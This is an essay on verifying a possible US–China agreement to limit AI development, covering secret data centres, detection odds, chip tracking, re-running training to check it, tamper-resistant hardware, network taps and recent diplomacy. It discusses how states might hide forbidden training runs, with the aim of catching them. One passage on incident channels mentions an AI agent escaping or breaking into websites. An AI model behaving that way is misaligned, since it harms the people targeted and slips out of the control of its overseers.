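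Building the site would attract much more attention. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and building the capsules takes similar skills. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the power cables such a site would need. These ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched off its transmitter.

Repairs could also reveal the site. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Technicians do many repairs by hand, so the operator would need much spare equipment or frequent visits by ship.

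Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater site is a possible but unlikely way to cheat. Underground sites and ordinary-looking industrial buildings would be easier to maintain and would attract less attention during construction, though they might be easier to find afterwards. Any of the three is a particular problem if it is finished before an agreement takes effect, because inspectors have missed the best time to look.

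### Spreading the work

A state might divide a project among many small sites, each too small to stand out. But every extra site needs chips, staff and a connection to the others, and gives inspectors another chance. Suppose a state divides a 100 MW project among 100 sites, and each has an independent 2% chance of discovery in a given year. The chance that someone finds at least one is:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

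If each site had only a 0.2% chance of being discovered, the overall chance would fall to 18%. Nobody knows the true figure for sites of this size, so the example doesn't show whether dividing the work makes a project harder to discover.

Finding one site is most useful if it leads inspectors to the others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes surprise inspections, which might turn up evidence at one site that links it to the whole network. MIRI thinks these and other methods together make it highly unlikely that a state could keep such an operation secret. MIRI is more confident than Koopmanschap and Barten, but it is defending its own proposed agreement, which includes inspection rights that no state has yet granted.

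Small sites may also be inside ordinary commercial data centres, where AI chips are unremarkable and the building already has power and cooling. Satellites would be little help in finding these sites, but sales records, staff or inspections might still reveal them.

### When several weak signals combine

Even if each clue is unreliable, several together can make detection likely. Suppose five independent signals, such as a satellite image and a report from a spy, each have a 30% chance of revealing a project in a given year. The chance that all five miss it is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the chance of detection is:

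1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

At that rate, a project would last about seven months on average before someone discovered it.

In practice, signals often fail together. Analysts who don't know where to look may miss the construction, the cooling equipment and the power lines all at once. If the five signals always succeeded or failed together, they would be no more useful than one signal.

More realistically, some projects are much better hidden than others. Suppose half are badly hidden, so that each signal has a 55% chance of revealing them, and half are well hidden, with only a 5% chance. The average is still 30%. The last column of the table shows how likely a state's partners should think it is that the state has a secret project after a year without a signal, assuming they initially put the chance at 10% and there are no false alarms.

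| How the signals behave | Detected within 1 year | Within 3 years | Chance of a secret project after a silent year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 83% | 99.5% | 2% |
| Half of projects well hidden | 60% | 77% | 4% |
| All succeed or fail together | 30% | 66% | 7% |

A well-hidden project in the second row would go undetected for almost four years on average. Adding a sixth satellite method would probably help less than adding a source that doesn't rely on satellites, such as interviews with engineers. Signals can also strengthen each other, because a defector may tell satellite analysts where to look.

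These percentages are only illustrations. Published studies provide more information about which sites can be detected than about how likely detection is in a given year or how long it would take.

### How better methods weaken a limit

As methods improve, a fixed limit on compute allows more capable models each year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, close to the rate given earlier, a project that needs 100 MW today needs about 11 MW in two years:

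100 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 11 MW

That is close to the size at which Clymer's software began to miss sites. Better chips could speed this up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in their performance per watt at about 1.6-fold a year.

| Years from now | Better methods only | Better methods and chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 1 | 33 MW | 21 MW |
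| 2 | 11 MW | 4.3 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 MW | 0.9 MW |

The last column applies only if the secret project can get new chips, which a good chip-tracking system should prevent. How fast methods improve is also uncertain. At the slowest rate given earlier, a halving every 14 months, the project would take nearly four years to shrink to 10 MW.

Outside observation could not enforce some of the proposed limits on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training above a certain amount. Two set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. A site with 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. Running for 90 days at 40% of the chips' rated speed, it could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the two lowest limits.

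This helps explain why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes the lowest limit, relies on keeping track of chips. The agreement would also restrict dangerous AI research, which could slow the improvement in methods, but research is hard to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, including some for finding secret projects, and ranks them by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks.

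Better methods also matter for the AI Futures Project's claim that China could do little with a hidden 1.5% of its chips. The group calculates that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But if methods improved threefold a year, in less than four years 1.5% of today's compute could do what all of it can do now. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a decisive advantage might require much more than today's total compute, and a small secret team might improve its methods more slowly. Still, the group accepts that better chips and methods limit how long any such agreement can work, since a dangerous project might eventually need only the hardware of a university department.

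### How secret nuclear plants came to light

Several states have secretly built plants to enrich uranium, which can fuel reactors or bombs. Others learned of them in different ways.

| Plant | How others learned of it |
|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | A defector and inspections after the 1991 Gulf War |
| Natanz, Iran | An exile group announced it in August 2002 |
| Fordow, Iran | The United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, using intelligence |
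| Yongbyon, North Korea | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists in November 2010 |

The public learned of Natanz and Fordow before either was finished, which supports Teague and colleagues' view that construction is the best time to look. Iraq shows that inspections can fail when they cover only what a state declares. International inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre before the war without discovering the secret programme. These are only the cases that came to light, so they probably make detection look easier than it is.

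Nuclear inspectors have an advantage that AI inspectors would lack. Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that are very hard to clean up. In 2003, inspectors found enriched uranium in samples from an Iranian workshop, even though Iran had renovated the building. Training a model leaves no radioactive particles, uses no ore that inspectors could weigh, and needs no test explosion. Afterward, a state could erase the files and return the chips to ordinary use.

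A large AI project uses far more electricity than a uranium centrifuge plant and needs tens of thousands of chips that only a few companies can make. But uranium enrichment has become easier to hide as it has become more efficient. Centrifuges need roughly a fiftieth of the electricity of gaseous diffusion, the method they replaced, so a secret plant no longer needs a huge power supply. Large AI projects may become easier to hide in a similar way, but much faster.

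*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz reports critics' objection that AI is digital and hard to detect, but thinks the comparison remains useful, partly because learning that a nuclear method would not work for AI is itself a lesson.

### Hiding the work at a known site

The Yongbyon plant was inside a nuclear complex that foreign analysts had watched by satellite for years. They could see the building but did not know it held centrifuges, about 2,000 according to North Korea. An AI data centre poses the same problem because outsiders can see the site but not whether it is training models.

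A state with a declared data centre of 1,000 MW could run a forbidden 100 MW project on a tenth of it. It would not need to smuggle chips, build anything or explain a new power line. One of the engineers might talk, but most other clues would be missing. Partners would need inspections or checks on the hardware to find out what the chips were doing.

A state that wants to cheat can choose the method least likely to be detected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore argues that a system of checks is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part, assuming that all methods are equally practical. Suppose a state's partners have an 83% chance each year of finding a secret site, but only a 20% chance of noticing forbidden work at a declared one. A careful cheat would use the declared site and would have about a 20% chance of being caught.

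## Can compliance be proved without giving secrets away?

An inspector with full access to a data centre would soon know whether it was training a forbidden model, but would also see the weights and methods its owner wants to protect. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this conflict is the main reason states seldom agree to limit weapons of any kind.

### When a deal is possible

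In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. But it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns, by attacking or by arming itself, than keep the deal. Suppose t is the chance that monitoring catches a cheat in a given period. A deal with inspections is possible if:

t_min ≤ t_max

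Here t_min is the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating, and t_max is the highest that the inspected state can safely allow. To find t_min, Coe and Vaynman compare what a cheat could gain with what it could lose. If payoffs in the next period count as much as payoffs today, cheating does not pay when:

(p + (1 − p) × t) × S ≥ p × G − k

A secret effort costs k and has probability p of succeeding within the period. G is what the cheat would gain by succeeding rather than being caught. S is the extra value the deal creates, which the cheat stands to lose. The bracket is the probability that the other state finds out, either because monitoring catches the effort or because the effort succeeds and becomes obvious.

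Suppose a period lasts three months, p is 10%, G is 50, k is 1 and S is 20. Monitoring then needs at least an 11% chance of catching a cheat in each period. If p rises to 30% because the cheat can work faster, monitoring needs at least a 57% chance.

The upper limit, t_max, depends on what else the inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections gave the monitoring state no military advantage, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting cheating was.

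In practice, inspections usually reveal more than whether a country is complying. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Inspectors therefore could not assure other countries that the programmes had been suspended, which contributed to the 2003 war.

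Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces for fear of revealing their weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections because it worried about Germany. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

### Why AI is a hard case

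Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst when a capability is small, quick to produce, similar to civilian technology and close to other secrets. Frontier data centres are large, but a chip that trains a forbidden model looks like one that serves customers. The evidence of what the chip did is stored on the same machines as the weights. Better methods also let a cheat succeed faster, which raises t_min.

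Unlike a missile inspector, who can't take a missile away, an inspector who can read a model's weights might leave with a copy of the model. The inspected state would then lose part of its lead even if nobody attacked it.

Some features of AI make inspections easier. Coe and Vaynman think a state has less to fear from inspections if civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on much of what happens there. This describes the United States better than China, so China might accept less inspection than the United States would.

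Some limits are also easier to check than others. A ban on building large data centres would be easier to check than a limit on what they may be used for. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman think inspectors could check a ban on producing bomb material more easily than a ban on putting it into bombs. But a ban on large data centres would also stop useful work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this dilemma for technologies with both military and civilian uses.

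### What each method can prove

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, divides the task into four parts. Inspectors need to know that the developer produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it claims, that the models comply with the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no secret sites exist. The table covers the main methods for checking known sites. Some of these methods also help to find secret sites.

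| Method | What it can prove | What it reveals | How it could fail | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many chips a state admits to having, and where | Each developer's capacity, and where to attack it | The state leaves chips off the list | Could start from sales records |
| Site inspection | The declared chips are there | Layout, security and whatever inspectors notice | The chips are there but do forbidden work | Long practice with nuclear sites |
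| Training records with partial re-computation | A model came from the declared run | Data, code and weights, unless the check is confidential | Forged records; a second, undeclared run | Needs more research |
| Hardware that reports or limits use | What a chip ran, or that it could not run something | Potentially everything on the chip | Hidden flaws; tampering | Some parts exist, but no design that rivals trust |
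| Network taps and power sensors | Activity matches the declared work | Traffic or power use, unless devices keep it sealed | Small jobs that fit within the margin of error | Designs and early tests |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff know of a violation | Methods that staff remember | Staff are loyal, frightened or uninformed | Could start soon |
| National technical means | Whatever a state's own spies and satellites find | Whatever the spies can steal | Deception; lost sources | In use |

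A chip inventory has to come early because inspectors can't account for the work of chips they don't know about. They could compare the inventory with sales records and then count chips at sites chosen at random. To stop a state from showing them the same chips twice, they could visit several sites on the same day or put tamper-evident seals on the chips.

A treaty could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors already presume a state has something to hide if it won't cooperate. This presumption can be wrong, as it was in Iraq, so a treaty also needs inspections that an honest state can accept.

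### Checking how a model was trained

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the training itself, and later work builds on his proposal. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they held. The developer would keep the training data, the settings and a series of intermediate copies of the model. An inspector could then pick two of these copies, rerun the training between them and check whether it turned the first into the second.

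The inspector doesn't have to repeat the whole run. Suppose a developer divides it into 10,000 stretches and forges 5% of them. If the inspector reruns 60 at random, the chance of picking at least one forged stretch is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

The inspector's reruns take only 0.6% of the original computation. If the developer forged 1% of the stretches, the chance of catching a forgery would fall to about 45%, and the inspector would need to rerun about 300 stretches to bring it back to 95%.

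A rerun may also give slightly different numbers, because chips can round differently when they divide up the work differently. The inspector has to allow for these differences, and a cheat could try to hide changes within that margin. Baker and colleagues also want better ways to detect data and code designed to pass a partial rerun. Even perfect records of one run don't show that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors also have to check that the declared work accounts for all the computation the site could have done.

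### Hardware that reports on itself

A chip could keep its own record of what it runs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study for the British research agency ARIA, discusses adding a "guarantee processor" to each AI device, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could report what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules.

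Each country would worry that another had built a secret weakness into the processor. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rivals could design the processor together and justify every choice, or that two blocs could each supply one, with the device locking itself if their outputs differed. In their illustration, using two processors might raise the cost of the protection from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

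Inspectors would also watch the factories and examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample would include at least one is:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

Sampling has only a 0.1% chance of catching a single compromised device. A secret training run would need many such devices, but Aarne and Petrie warn that one might be enough to extract a powerful model. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a forbidden training run than at preventing theft.

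Hardware that can block forbidden work can also give someone power over another country's computers. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any use of that power. They add that some existing chips may not be secure enough for built-in checks and might need replacing, whereas a state could fit some external devices to chips it already has.

### People as a source of evidence

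Engineers at a large site may know about forbidden work even if its machines show nothing unusual. Inspectors could interview them separately and look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple, and both have precedents. Their usefulness depends on how many people know about the violation and whether those people would lie to hide it or fear retaliation by the state.

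An engineer can also reveal an algorithmic insight in one sentence of an interview, so interviewers would have to ask what work the engineer did and who ordered it, not how the model achieves its results. Baker and colleagues want whistleblowing programmes to be narrow and non-public for a similar reason. They say better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

The six "layers" in their paper are security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each could eventually verify compliance by itself, and several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. They base this on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts, not on trials. They expect that it will remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

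### Checking what one cluster did

Suppose a company has a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips and claims that for 90 days it used the cluster only to serve an approved model to customers. An inspector with full access could read the logs, examine the weights and code, and rerun any job. This would be convincing evidence if the logs were complete, but the inspector would have seen nearly everything worth stealing.

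A confidential check could work like this:

1. Before the 90 days begin, the company gives the inspector a hash of the approved model's weights and code. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
2. Devices on the network cables record the data that enters and leaves each group of chips. They encrypt the recordings, which stay at the site.
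3. Afterwards, the inspector picks moments at random. The company could not have known which ones to prepare for.
4. A small computer that both sides have examined and guard together reruns the work from those moments and compares the results with the recordings.
5. Power sensors estimate how much work the chips did in total, and the small computer compares this with the declared amount.

The table shows what the inspector would learn each way.

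| Item | With full access | With the confidential check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole file | A hash |
| Code and methods | Everything | A hash |
| Customers' questions | All of them | None |
| Work at a chosen moment | The job itself | "Match" or "no match" |
| Total computation | Detailed logs | Whether the totals agree, within a margin of error |

A hundred answers of "match" or "no match" contain at most 100 bits of information, while a 1-terabyte model contains 8 trillion. If the equipment works as designed, the inspector learns almost nothing about the model.

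The power sensors alone would leave a large gap. A cluster of this size can do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the estimate could be wrong by 10%, the company could hide about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as DeepSeek used to train V3.

The recordings could close much of this gap. If forbidden work were visible in 10% of the recorded moments, 100 random checks would almost certainly find it. But a job that ran entirely within one group of chips might never cross a cable that the devices record. Baker and colleagues say the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware close to the chips. A match would also not show that the approved model is safe.

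### Designs and tests in 2026

Work on the equipment is at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture a cluster's network traffic so that both sides could check it later. The paper gives a schematic design and leaves open which work an agreement should allow.

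Another approach measures the electric current that feeds each chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses data from November that include recordings of Nvidia H200 NVL chips during training, serving and work unrelated to AI. Some recordings contain training hidden within a period of declared serving, which is how the company in the example might cheat.

This is a more useful test than asking software to tell ordinary training from ordinary serving, because a cheat would try to make the two look alike. But a state could study the sensor and adjust its training until the current looked right. Researchers can't say how the equipment would perform against a government until teams have tried to fool it.

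### Could weak security take the place of inspections?

Some people think poor security could make an agreement easier. If spies already let the United States and China see into each other's projects, neither government has to invite inspectors in, and neither would have many secrets left to lose if it did.

This argument has some historical support, since the interwar limits on warships depended on spying. Coe and Vaynman's model also allows a deal without inspections if spying is good enough. In the earlier example, a deal required each side to have an 11% chance of catching a cheat every three months. If leaks raised that chance from 5% to 30%, a deal would become possible.

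Spies inside an AI company may steal its methods as well as learn what it is doing, whereas counting a rival's battleships doesn't help a navy build one. A state with stolen methods can cheat faster. The table keeps spies' chance of detection at 30% and changes only p, the chance that a secret project succeeds within three months.

| Effect of stolen methods | Chance that a secret project succeeds (p) | Detection needed | Is spying enough? |
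|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 11% | Yes |
| Moderate | 15% | 21% | Yes |
| Large | 30% | 57% | No |

These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that leaks can make a deal harder even while each side sees more of the other's projects. The leaks would also have to run both ways. If China saw far more of American projects than the United States saw of Chinese ones, only China could check whether the other side was complying.

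Intelligence from spying is also poor evidence in a dispute. A government that accuses a rival of cheating may have to reveal an informant or a software flaw to convince anyone else, and then it loses that source. If it says nothing, its allies have little reason to punish the rival. An inspection report avoids this problem because both sides agreed in advance how inspectors would collect the evidence.

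A spy's access can also end at any time, for example when a company fixes a security flaw for ordinary reasons or an informant changes jobs. The spying state can't complain that it has lost access, and may not know whether the silence means compliance. If the company discovers the spy, it can feed the spy false information. An agreement, by contrast, can require regular access and treat any interruption as a breach.

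Spying is therefore a useful addition to agreed checks but a weak substitute for them. It may work for checking limits on large objects, such as data centres, that outsiders can observe without taking anything. It is much less suitable for checking limits on what happens inside the computers.

### Why strong security may have to come first

Inspections bring new people and devices close to a company's most valuable files. Coe and Vaynman note that inspectors may include spies who recruit sources or collect information for an attack. A network tap with a hidden flaw could be even more useful to a thief, because it sits where a cluster's data passes. A company that can't protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service would be unwise to let that service's government help install equipment in its data centre.

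Better security makes it safer to allow more inspection. If the weights stay encrypted while in use and the checking equipment can send out only short reports, even a dishonest inspector could take very little data. At 1,000 bits a second, copying a terabyte would take about 250 years. A short description of a training method could still leak, so the equipment would also need to limit which messages it can send.

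Some security features can also help verify compliance. Secure boot makes a chip check its basic software before starting. This keeps out intruders and could also assure an inspector that nobody has replaced the recording software. Baker and colleagues note that some versions of these features are already common because they protect against hackers. Money spent on protecting weights could therefore also help build a verification system.

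If the United States and China both reached the highest security level before agreeing on inspections, there would be a period when neither spies nor inspectors could see anything, and each country would know less about the other than it does now. They could reduce this risk by starting with checks that don't require access to the weights, such as chip counts, visits to the outside of server halls and interviews limited in scope, and then adding more intrusive equipment as security improved.

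Evaluators embedded in American companies could help test some of these procedures, but China would be unlikely to trust their findings. It would need to choose or examine the people and equipment itself, so a domestic system could not be used internationally without changes.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to limit its development or to inspect each other's data centres. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out export controls on chips.

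Both governments confirmed the dialogue and an incident channel after Xi's visit to Washington later that month. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their almost identical statements. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council "in November 2026".

Bessent later said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

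Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Press accounts of the summit do not describe a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place in any other form.

Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance would be especially hard to check because the evidence would be inside military command systems that neither side would want to show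 the other.

### What an incident channel can and can't do

A channel for incident warnings is much easier to arrange than verification. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a government might send an alert when an AI agent breaks into websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant an alert. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

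Even a short warning that an AI agent has escaped reveals to the other government that the agent exists and roughly what it can do. The sender might therefore wait too long or leave out important details. The receiver can't tell from the message alone whether the incident was an accident or an attack. A channel may still prevent a panic if officials have dealt with each other before. For this reason, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two countries to develop a habit of talking.

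The American and Chinese armed forces are already in closer contact. Defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The newspaper reported in early December that Trump and Xi were about to meet for the fourth time that year.

Talks can also reveal information. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials saw AI safety talks as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China can presumably learn from American questions too. The problem is milder than with inspections, and each side can control it by choosing what to say.

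### Would better tools lead to an agreement?

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that verification matters only once rivals are willing in principle to make a deal. That willingness is doubtful in AI. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" in AI, and Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". Washington had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met.

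But a hostile relationship doesn't rule out an agreement. War on the Rocks argues that states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), suggests that political change inside a country can create an opening, according to New Books Network's summary. Baker and colleagues think a frightening accident might do the same, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did for nuclear arms control. If so, governments might suddenly want verification equipment that takes years to develop.

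The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asks for tools to pace AI development. These would have to include ways to verify compliance, because a developer that slows down needs to know that its rivals have slowed down too. Companies could begin without a treaty by letting researchers fit network taps and sensors to a few of the companies' clusters. Baker and colleagues propose voluntary pilots of this kind, along with research funding and contests in which teams try to defeat the equipment.
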